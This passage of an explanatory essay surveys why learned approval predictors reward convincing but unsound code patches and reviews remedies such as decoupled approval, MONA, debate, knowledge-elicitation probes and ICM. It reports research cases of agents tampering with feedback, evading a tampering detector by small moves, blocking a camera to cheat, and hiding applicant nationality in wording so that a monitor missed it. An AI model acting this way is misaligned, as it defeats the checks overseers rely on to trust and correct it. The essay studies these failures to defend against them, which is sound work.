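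Developers would have to keep the ratings from week-long reviews separate from the quick ones. If the predictor's input doesn't distinguish them and there are 100 quick ratings for every slow one, its best output for a patch rated 0.9 in quick reviews and 0.5 in week-long ones is (100 × 0.9 + 0.5)/101, or about 0.896. One solution is to include the length of the review in the input and have the predictor estimate the week-long rating.

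Even then, the predictor would not reach the informed rating of 0, because the documents don't mention the contractor's program. Extra time may also help less than hoped even when the evidence is available. Casper and colleagues cite a study of AI-written summaries in which human evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors.

### Rare actions that checks miss

A disastrous action can be so rare that a wrong prediction about it hardly affects the predictor's average error. If the predictor is completely wrong about one patch in 100,000, that adds only 0.00001 to the average.

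| How often the action occurs | Chance that 1,000 checks miss it | Checks needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once in 100 | 0.004% | About 300 |
| Once in 1,000 | 37% | About 3,000 |
| Once in 100,000 | 99% | About 300,000 |

If 1,000 checks turn up no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 300 failures in 100,000 patches.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) found this problem in trained reinforcement-learning agents. Random testing could miss failures entirely, sometimes even when it used as much computation as training. They recommend searching for failures deliberately. Developers can also use a red team, which tries to find situations where the agent would do something catastrophic. Christiano's essay *learning with catastrophes* (2016) concludes that this approach has serious problems and can't work on its own, but that it seems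 possible to combine with other techniques. Whoever judges the red team's findings must also be able to recognize a catastrophe.

*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes to make up for rare detection with large penalties. Suppose an agent gains 0.9 from an unsound patch, reviewers check 1% of patches, and they find the fault in 5% of the unsound ones they check. The chance of detection is 1 in 2,000, so the penalty would have to exceed 1,800 for the agent to lose on average.

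The proposal requires only that the chance of detection be greater than zero, but raters can reject a patch without detecting a fault. In the patch example, they reject 10% of intricate patches, whether sound or unsound. A penalty for rejected patches would therefore discourage both kinds equally, however large it was.

### Why evaluation by the same raters looks reassuring

Developers might also use the 1,000 checks to choose which predictor to deploy. They could count an output above 0.5 as a prediction of approval and measure how often each predictor agrees with the raters.

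| Predictor | Agrees with the raters | Agrees with informed approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | 98% | 90% |
| Informed | 90% | 100% |

The naive predictor scores eight percentage points higher, far more than chance would explain with 1,000 checks. The evaluation correctly measures agreement with the raters but ranks the predictors in the wrong order for anyone who wants sound patches.

Comparing raters with each other wouldn't expose the problem. Two independent raters agree on an intricate patch 82% of the time, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Across all patches, they agree about 96% of the time.

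Casper and colleagues describe a similar problem with the usual test of a reward model, in which developers train an agent on the model's scores and ask people to judge the agent's output. Training and evaluation both rely on human approval, so their failures "will be correlated". They also cite a study in which people missed security vulnerabilities introduced by AI coding assistants. Reviewers who miss such a fault during training would probably miss it in the evaluation too. Casper and colleagues recommend using several safety measures that fail in different ways, though they acknowledge that such measures may be hard to find.

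### Decoupled approval

A capable agent might also interfere with the ratings, for example by altering the software that records them. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) designed a training method that removes the incentive to do this.

Suppose an agent fixes a bug half the time and breaks the rating software the other half. Raters score the fix 1 and the break 0, but breaking the software adds 10 to the next rating. In ordinary training, the agent receives a rating for the action it took, so it gets 1 for fixing the bug and 10 for breaking the software, and it learns to break the software.

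With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently. It carries out one, asks for a rating of the other, and learns only from that rating. Whichever action it asks about, there is a 50% chance that the action it carried out has inflated the rating by 10. The average rating is therefore 6 for the fix and 5 for the tampering, so the fix leads by 1, as it would if tampering were impossible.

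The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks recorded the feedback, so the agent could change the recorded feedback by moving the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
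| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Training with feedback the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval rows are for policy-gradient training. The detector penalized the tampering it detected, but the agent learned to evade detection by moving each block a little at a time. Decoupled approval limited tampering as well as training with secure feedback did, and the remaining 6% was presumably mostly accidental.

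In these experiments, the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so it was accurate by design. The theory also assumes that approval is accurate and that tampering shifts every rating by the same amount. A polished write-up violates the second assumption because it raises only the rating of its own patch. If raters approve an unsound patch 90% of the time, its average rating is 0.9 whether or not the agent carries it out.

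Decoupling could even increase rater error. Uesato and colleagues note that raters may find it harder to evaluate actions the agent doesn't take, because they have to imagine what would have happened. For example, a reviewer would have to judge the database patch without seeing it run.

### Withholding approval from whatever a rater cannot follow

Developers could instead tell raters to reject any action they can't follow. Raters who followed this rule perfectly would approve no unsound patches, but they would also reject all 10,000 sound intricate ones. The predictor would learn to give every intricate patch a score near 0. These scores would be no better as estimates of soundness than giving every intricate patch 0.9, but they would be much safer to act on.

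The rule works only if raters know when they don't understand something. Suppose clear explanations convince them that they understand half of the intricate patches, sound and unsound alike, and that they approve 90% of that half.

| How raters treat intricate patches | Sound patches approved, of 50,000 | Unsound patches approved, of 50,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They trust the write-ups | 49,000 | 9,000 |
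| They reject everything they can't follow | 40,000 | 0 |
| They try to, but half only seem clear | 44,500 | 4,500 |

In the last case, the rule halves the number of unsound approvals, but half of the intricate patches that raters approve are still unsound. The rule also rewards an agent for making patches seem clear. If the agent drafts many explanations and submits the one with the highest predicted approval, more intricate patches will seem clear, and the number of unsound approvals will rise back toward 9,000.

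It is also hard to define what it means for a reviewer to follow an action. Every action has some consequences a reviewer can foresee and others they can't. The reviewer of the database patch may understand every line without knowing about the contractor's program.

Developers can avoid some of the damage to the predictor by recording "I can't follow this" separately from "this is bad". One model could then predict whether a rater will follow a patch, and another could predict approval for the patches that raters follow. The agent could decline patches that the first model flags as too hard to follow. The second model would not learn that intricate patches are bad, but it also wouldn't learn which of them are sound, and it would still learn from mistaken approvals of patches that only seemed clear.

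*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which Lindner discussed on AXRP, applies a milder version of the rule. Part of the reward for each step is an approval score for how useful the step looks for the future. Training ignores all later rewards, so the agent gains nothing from a long-term plan unless its steps look useful to the approver. The aim is to keep the agent to strategies the approver understands, since people can only guess whether other strategies are good.

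In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide clues about nationality in its wording, and a monitor did not catch them. With MONA, the model did not learn to do this, and it performed about as well as it could have without using nationality.

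MONA protects against schemes that take several steps, but not against a single action that looks better than it is, such as submitting an unsound patch with a persuasive write-up. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such actions are easier to detect and usually less dangerous, and they advise making each step no larger than people can evaluate accurately. That could help if reviewers can divide a patch into simple parts, but not if the fault lies in how the parts interact.

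Both the strict rule and MONA give up some useful actions. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to achieve with MONA, because the move's value surprised human experts. They consider this loss acceptable for systems far more capable than people, but don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. A commenter on *MONA*, the blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, proposed a stricter version for written reasoning. Raters would mark down any leap they couldn't follow, even a correct one, and prefer a longer series of steps that each make sense. This would preserve only the useful conclusions that an AI can explain in small steps.

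Replacing exact approval with a learned predictor may reduce performance further. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied a small grid world where an agent should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the original experiments, an agent trained with exact approval behaved as intended 99.9% of the time, while one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time. With Heath's best learned predictor, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this low rate to too little training. The run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it is weak evidence of how well learned approval could eventually work.

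Raters could recover some of the lost actions by relying on a track record. If 50 similar patches have worked, a reviewer might reasonably approve the next one without understanding it. But a patch with a leak that nobody noticed also counts as a success. Farquhar and colleagues found a related problem when they based approval on outcomes in the loan task. They let a frozen copy of the model finish each application and used the result as the approval score. The agent again learned to convey nationality, this time through how favorably it described the applicant.

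## Labels and methods that point the predictor toward informed approval

Separating labels match informed approval in cases where naive approval differs. For example, the informed predictor gives the label "reject" a probability of 0.95 on an unsound, intricate patch with a polished write-up, while the naive predictor gives it 0.1. That label multiplies the odds favoring the informed predictor by 9.5, which adds about 2.25 nats to the log odds. A correct label on a sound, intricate patch shifts the log odds by only about 0.05 nats, because both predictors give approval a high probability.

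If developers pick intricate patches at random to verify, about half will be unsound, and each verified label will shift the log odds toward informed approval by about 1.15 nats on average. Ten labels then shift the odds by a factor of about 100,000. But each ordinary rating of an intricate patch shifts the log odds about 1.2 nats the other way, so if the training data already include 200 such ratings, developers need about 210 verified labels to cancel them out. They would do better to leave out the ordinary ratings, or to include each label's source in the predictor's input and set it to "verified" when they query the predictor.

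A handful of labels could therefore be enough to choose between these two predictors. The harder problems are finding someone or something that can tell sound patches from unsound ones, and ruling out other predictors that also fit the new labels.

### Faults that someone planted

A person who plants a fault can label it correctly. A company could pay programmers to hide faults in patches, write persuasive descriptions of the patches, and record what they did. The vault operator that Christiano and colleagues imagine produces labels the same way.

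The operator can fool the watchers without being cleverer than they are, because a single trick they haven't considered is enough.

But these labels also fit a predictor that searches for every trick a person could think of. This predictor may miss some of the operator's tricks. If the AI's own model of the vault also fails to capture them, the direct translator misses them too, so no label fits the translator better.

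A predictor that caught every fault a programmer could plant would still be much better than one that approves anything polished. But planted faults may have a recognizable style, so the predictor could learn the habits of the people who planted them and miss faults that an AI agent introduces by accident.

### Later outcomes and machine checks

Some labels don't depend on anyone's opinion of the action. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys rewards that come from comparing an answer with a known solution, running code, submitting work to a formal checker, or observing what changes in an environment. Any of these can show that an answer is wrong even when a rater found the write-up convincing.

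Lean, a programming language for checking mathematical proofs, is an especially strict example. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, so a person who can't follow a long proof can still label it correctly. But Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its readers think it means. For example, a proof that only authorized programs can read the temporary store in the database patch would be valid even if the list of authorized programs wrongly included the contractor's.

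Developers can also wait and label patches by their outcomes. Suppose they run the 20,000 intricate patches for a year, and half of the unsound ones cause a failure that someone notices. The patches with no known failure then include 10,000 sound ones and 5,000 unsound ones. The unsound share has fallen from a half to a third, so the labels have improved, but the predictor that best fits them estimates whether anyone will notice a failure within a year. An agent that searches for high scores will tend to find patches whose faults stay hidden for more than a year.

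Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence. They also point out that many tasks, such as creative writing and open-ended questions, have no exact checks.

### Raters with AI assistants

An AI assistant can help most when the evidence is available but tedious to find. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied 66 law students reviewing the kind of case that courts decide without hearing from the defendant. The assistant cited documents, so students could check its claims. On legal requirements that took extensive searching, it reduced errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. A similar assistant could point a code reviewer to the one page that describes who can read a file.

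When raters have trouble understanding the evidence, developers could use debate, in which AI systems argue for competing answers before a judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.61% after. Measuring the judges' beliefs beforehand helps separate the debate's effect from what they already knew. Their accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.56% to 58.43%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this rise is not evidence of a real effect. Weaker AI judges had mixed results, including some declines.

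Even after the debate, the human judges were wrong more than 40% of the time. Their most confident judgments were more reliable, so developers could keep only those as labels.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate as a way for a weaker AI judge to label a stronger model's answers for training. It compares debate with showing the judge only the answer, and with consultancy, in which a single AI argues its case. The paper also describes earlier work on four oversight games. In that work, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

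Assistance can also add mistakes. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about an AI fact-checking assistant, Bridgers (2024) explains that average accuracy can hide these mistakes. Raters may do better overall with the assistant but worse than they would alone when it is wrong. They may also distrust it when it is right.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that raters relied too much on the assistant when they saw its verdict together with either its confidence or its evidence and reasoning. The paper measured this on cases where the assistant was at most 62% confident, which is when independent human judgment is most useful.

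Suppose an assistant finds the fault in 80% of unsound intricate patches, raises no false alarms, and raters always follow its advice. The raters then approve 2,000 unsound patches instead of 9,000. But they approve every unsound patch the assistant misses, whereas alone they would have rejected 10% of those. If the missed patches have something in common, such as involving undocumented programs, a predictor can easily learn to approve patches like them.

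### Why better-informed raters leave the problem open

A predictor that simulates the rater and the assistant together fits all the assisted labels. Christiano and colleagues argue that this can be true even if the assistants are honest and explain everything they can.

They argue that training an AI to know something may take less computation than training an assistant to explain it. Training adjusts an AI's internal calculations directly, and nobody has to understand the changes, whereas an assistant has to turn knowledge into explanations that people can follow. For example, training a system that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does might take far more computation than training a more powerful version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. If so, the AI that proposes the actions may know things that raters cannot learn from any assistant that developers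 have the resources to build. A predictor that simulates the best-informed rater those resources allow will miss those things.

Christiano and colleagues also consider imitative generalization, which searches directly for the change to people's beliefs that would most improve their predictions. This could find ideas that ordinary science would reach much more slowly. But the beliefs that predict best may not contain the concepts people care about. Someone who adopted them might predict the camera footage perfectly and still be unable to tell whether the diamond is in the room.

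"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" concludes that better data must be combined with penalties or some other source of inductive bias. The Alignment Research Center later described counterexamples to the main families among 197 proposals. These worst-case arguments don't show that assisted labels are useless in ordinary software, where people can understand most faults once someone points them out.

### Many weak labels or a few good ones

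Verified labels are expensive, so developers have to decide how many to buy. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice using language tasks with known answers. They priced correct labels at $1 each and weak labels, generated by a model with half a billion parameters, at $0.10 each. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the weak labels and then on the correct ones. The table shows the best results at each budget, averaged over three datasets.

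| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a budget of $257, the best mixture is roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones. A developer with less money can't buy enough correct labels to train on, so a large number of weak ones works better. Weak labels are no longer worth buying when the budget is much larger.

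This advice applies only if the weak labels are better than chance. Ratings of intricate patches are 50% accurate, so developers should spend the whole budget for those patches on verified labels, even if each costs 100 times as much as a weak label.

A larger model may need very few correct labels. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 256 or 1,024 correct labels brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew, but did not reliably do the same for an 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with 10 correct labels, the smallest number OpenAI's fine-tuning service would accept. The weak labels in this experiment were 70.2% accurate, so about three of the ten correct labels would have contradicted the weak ones.

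Mallen and Belrose caution that GPT-4o-mini may have had an advantage, because OpenAI had already trained it to answer questions and may have built other improvements into its fine-tuning service. Many of the answers were probably in the model's pretraining text too, so ten labels might not be enough for faults nobody has written about. The study didn't test whether a few labels can raise accuracy above 99%, a level developers might want before letting an agent change a customer database.

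Developers can choose which cases to verify. Mallen and Belrose trained a model on weak labels, then bought correct labels for the cases where its probability was closest to 0.5. At $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. In the patch example, this method would select the intricate patches, because the naive predictor gives them 0.9, which is closer to 0.5 than the 0.95 or 0.05 it gives simple patches. But if persuasive write-ups pushed the intricate patches to 0.99, the method would select simple patches instead.

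### Asking for an informed person's opinion

Developers could also try to change what the predictor estimates without collecting more labels, by prompting it to predict how a reviewer who fully understood a patch would rate that patch. This is close to the question Christiano would ask a machine that understands English. A language model has been trained on many reviews by people who found the fault, and the new wording might lead it to use what it learned from them.

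Prompt wording can affect how accurately probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) identify true answers. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They added an introduction about a Professor Smith, who researches each answer carefully "without falling prey to any common myths". This made the probes more accurate on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, as did keeping the instructions but removing the professor. The differences were less systematic in other models.

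The researchers see this as a weakness, because a method that detects knowledge shouldn't depend on such details. They could tell which wording worked best only because they had the right answers, which developers don't have for actions that raters can't judge.

Prompting a model for one property may also produce answers that track another. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested prompts and probes that used either no labels or only labels from an easier task. The test statements came from a fact-checking website and had unrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. Every method's answers matched political leaning better than accuracy when the model was prompted for political leaning, and nearly every method's answers still did when it was prompted for accuracy. A predictor might similarly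 respond to the polish of a write-up when prompted to judge its soundness.

Even if the model follows the instruction, it has to predict how an informed reviewer would judge the action. It can draw on what real experts have written about familiar kinds of leak, but it may miss a new kind just as the actual reviewer does. A few verified labels would help, because developers could attach the new wording to them and show the model what "fully understood" means in practice.

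### Extending the corrections that people make

People sometimes change their minds after studying an action, and a predictor could learn from the pattern of these corrections. One proposal, from an online discussion of AI alignment, is to give each situation a familiarity score.

- When familiarity is high, the algorithm treats people's ratings as accurate.
- When it is medium, people sometimes conclude after careful thought that their first rating was wrong, and the algorithm learns from those cases.
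- When it is low, the algorithm assumes that some ratings are wrong in ways that even careful thought would not reveal. It tries to work out which ones by extending the pattern from the medium cases.

Unlike ordinary training, this algorithm explicitly allows for mistaken approval. The proposal's author did not expect it to work as stated.

Suppose a week of study doesn't change the ratings of simple patches, but lowers approval of moderately complex ones from 90% to 50%. Extending this trend in a straight line might lower predicted approval of intricate patches by 80 percentage points, to 10%. The predictor would then give 0.1 to all intricate patches, sound or unsound, in effect rejecting everything that is hard to follow.

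The corrections to individual patches are more informative than the average. If a week of study shows which moderately complex patches leak data, the corrected ratings are separating labels, and they favor a predictor that detects leaks. But a predictor of considered approval fits those ratings just as well, and it would predict approval for an intricate patch whose leak a week of study doesn't reveal.

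A critic in the same discussion objected that the method needs a good prior assumption about what correct judgments look like, since nobody can supply feedback on the hardest cases. It isn't clear what "correct" means for those cases, because no one can think about a case for 500 years. The author replied that people do know some warning signs, such as an unusually seductive presentation. A developer could use these signs to make the predictor score polished write-ups lower, but that alone would not show which patches are sound.

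Canavan and colleagues provide some related evidence on how far a model can extend what it learns from easy cases. They trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge whether sequences of computer commands were malicious. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random safe example above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe scored 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter model.

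But the methods they tested did not reliably distinguish questions that have a right answer from questions that don't. The researchers mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions, which have no objectively right answer. A good method would score the opinions near the middle, but their scores varied about as widely as those for mathematics, so a confident score did not show that the question had an answer. A similar failure in the familiarity proposal would produce firm verdicts on patches where the pattern of corrections gives no guidance.

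### Reading knowledge from inside the model

A model may represent the fault in a patch even if its output follows the rater's judgment. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models to test whether developers can recover such knowledge. They fine-tuned each of eight language models on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. He calls a product review positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words, much as a rater might approve anything with a polished write-up.

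The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. In the training cases, the correct answer is also what the model will output, so a probe could learn to track either. The same ambiguity exists between the informed and naive predictors.

The best probes mostly tracked the correct answer. The lower baseline was an AUROC of 0.53, from probes trained on Bob's answers, and the upper baseline was 0.87, from probes trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best method that used only Alice's easy questions reached 0.79, about 75% of the way between them. Results were better for models built on more capable base models.

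A language model processes text in a series of layers. Probes on the middle layers usually found the correct answer whatever the model went on to output, but probes on later layers sometimes reproduced Bob's mistakes. Reward models usually compute their scores from the final layer, so a developer might get closer to informed approval by using an earlier one.

Mallen and colleagues also trained a detector to recognize unusual internal activity, using only Alice's easy questions as examples of normal behavior. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Developers could use such a detector to choose which patches to send for expensive verification.

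The researchers suggest a use close to the patch example. If a model has learned to write insecure code in some contexts, a probe trained on code that people can judge might detect vulnerabilities in code that they can't. Their experiments support this, but the models had also learned from Alice's correct answers, which may have made the right answers easier to find. An approval predictor trained only on the judgments of misled raters would lack that advantage. The largest model tested also had only 12 billion parameters.

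More recent methods go beyond simple probes. *MechELK* (2026) locates the parts of a model that seem to carry an answer, tests whether they affect its behavior, and then strengthens them without retraining the model. It reports finding hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's output was wrong or evasive. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report the model's knowledge, so it needs no outside decoder. A persona might be easier to question than a probe, but its reports are also text, and its training could reward saying what people expect.

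### Probes that learn without labels

Supervised probes need correct labels on easy cases. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) tries to do without them by using the logic of true and false statements. A probe *p* reads the model's activity for a question followed by "Yes" and for the same question followed by "No". Training then minimizes

[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))²

The first part of the loss is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. A probe whose probabilities are consistent and confident therefore has a low loss.

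Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can achieve the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. Suppose a probe for the question "Is this patch sound?" tracks only whether the patch's write-up is longer than 500 words. It gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" when the write-up is long, and the reverse when it is short. Both parts of the loss are zero, although the outputs don't depend on whether the patch is sound.

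This happened in their experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about movie reviews, and many of the probes learned to detect which word had been added. Accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. When they instead added the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than whether the review was positive.

In a subtler test, Alice never stated an opinion on the question. Earlier examples in the prompt showed that she always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then reproduced her wrong answers about companies, while doing well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting values, so whether a developer got a good one was a matter of luck.

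Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have similar trouble, because a capable model can represent many people's beliefs, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. They doubt the reply that a model may contain few enough such sets of beliefs for developers to list them all and pick out the model's own. Representing the views of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. The model could easily represent the rater's beliefs about polished patches too.

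The results with Bob are more mixed. Mallen and colleagues found that CCS probes trained on Alice's easy questions recovered 54% of the gap on average and rarely switched to Bob's answers. The main attraction of learning without labels is that developers can train on cases they can't judge, but training CCS on all the questions, including Bob's, reduced the average recovery to 15%.

### Labels that fit together

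Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a stronger method, internal coherence maximization (ICM). It searches for a set of labels with a high value of

α × (how well the model can predict each label from the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most probable given the others, and resolves any contradictions. It usually keeps changes that improve the total and sometimes keeps others, so that it doesn't get stuck. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

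The table compares models fine-tuned on ICM's labels with models fine-tuned on labels from outside. The last column is for CCS probes.

| Task | ICM's labels | Outside labels | Source of outside labels | CCS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% | Correct answers | 67.0% |
| Common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | Correct answers | 63.0% |
| Helpful and harmless replies | 68.0% | 65.5% | One human rating per pair | 53.0% |

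The result on misconceptions is especially relevant because a typical rater may believe the wrong answer to those questions. ICM did nearly as well on them as training on the correct answers. In another test, the task was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators were 60% accurate on the test examples, while ICM reached about 80%, as good as training on correct labels. The result on helpful replies is less informative about rater error because the test labels were the majority verdict of four people.

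Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from another reward model, so they don't show whether an informed rater would prefer either assistant.

ICM can't discover a preference that the pretrained model doesn't already associate with the task. In one test, the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. Informed approval depends partly on such preferences, so developers would still need people's ratings to learn, for example, how much risk those people would accept.

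*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes that ICM, debate and related methods all search for the behavior that is jointly most probable under a pretrained model, which serves as the prior. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best prior available in practice because it has learned from the largest sample of data. For intricate patches, these methods replace the raters' judgment with whatever pattern the pretrained model gives the highest probability.

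That pattern may be something other than soundness, such as the polish of the write-up. Suppose the model predicts each label from the others with probability 0.9 if the labels follow soundness, and 0.99 if they follow polish. Over 1,000 patches, the labels based on polish score about 95 nats higher.

Canavan and colleagues tested several methods for this kind of failure, using a method related to ICM that takes less compute and produces similarly accurate labels. They took pairs of solutions to math problems and added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen one. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, probably because punctuation is less prominent in the model. Combining several probes, or mixing unsupervised training with labels from easy cases, only partly helped.

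They warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because developers turn to these methods when they have no correct labels to test against. Even a set of verified patches too small to train on would help. If developers verified 20 random intricate patches, a method that approves everything polished would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, while a method that is 95% accurate would almost always do so.
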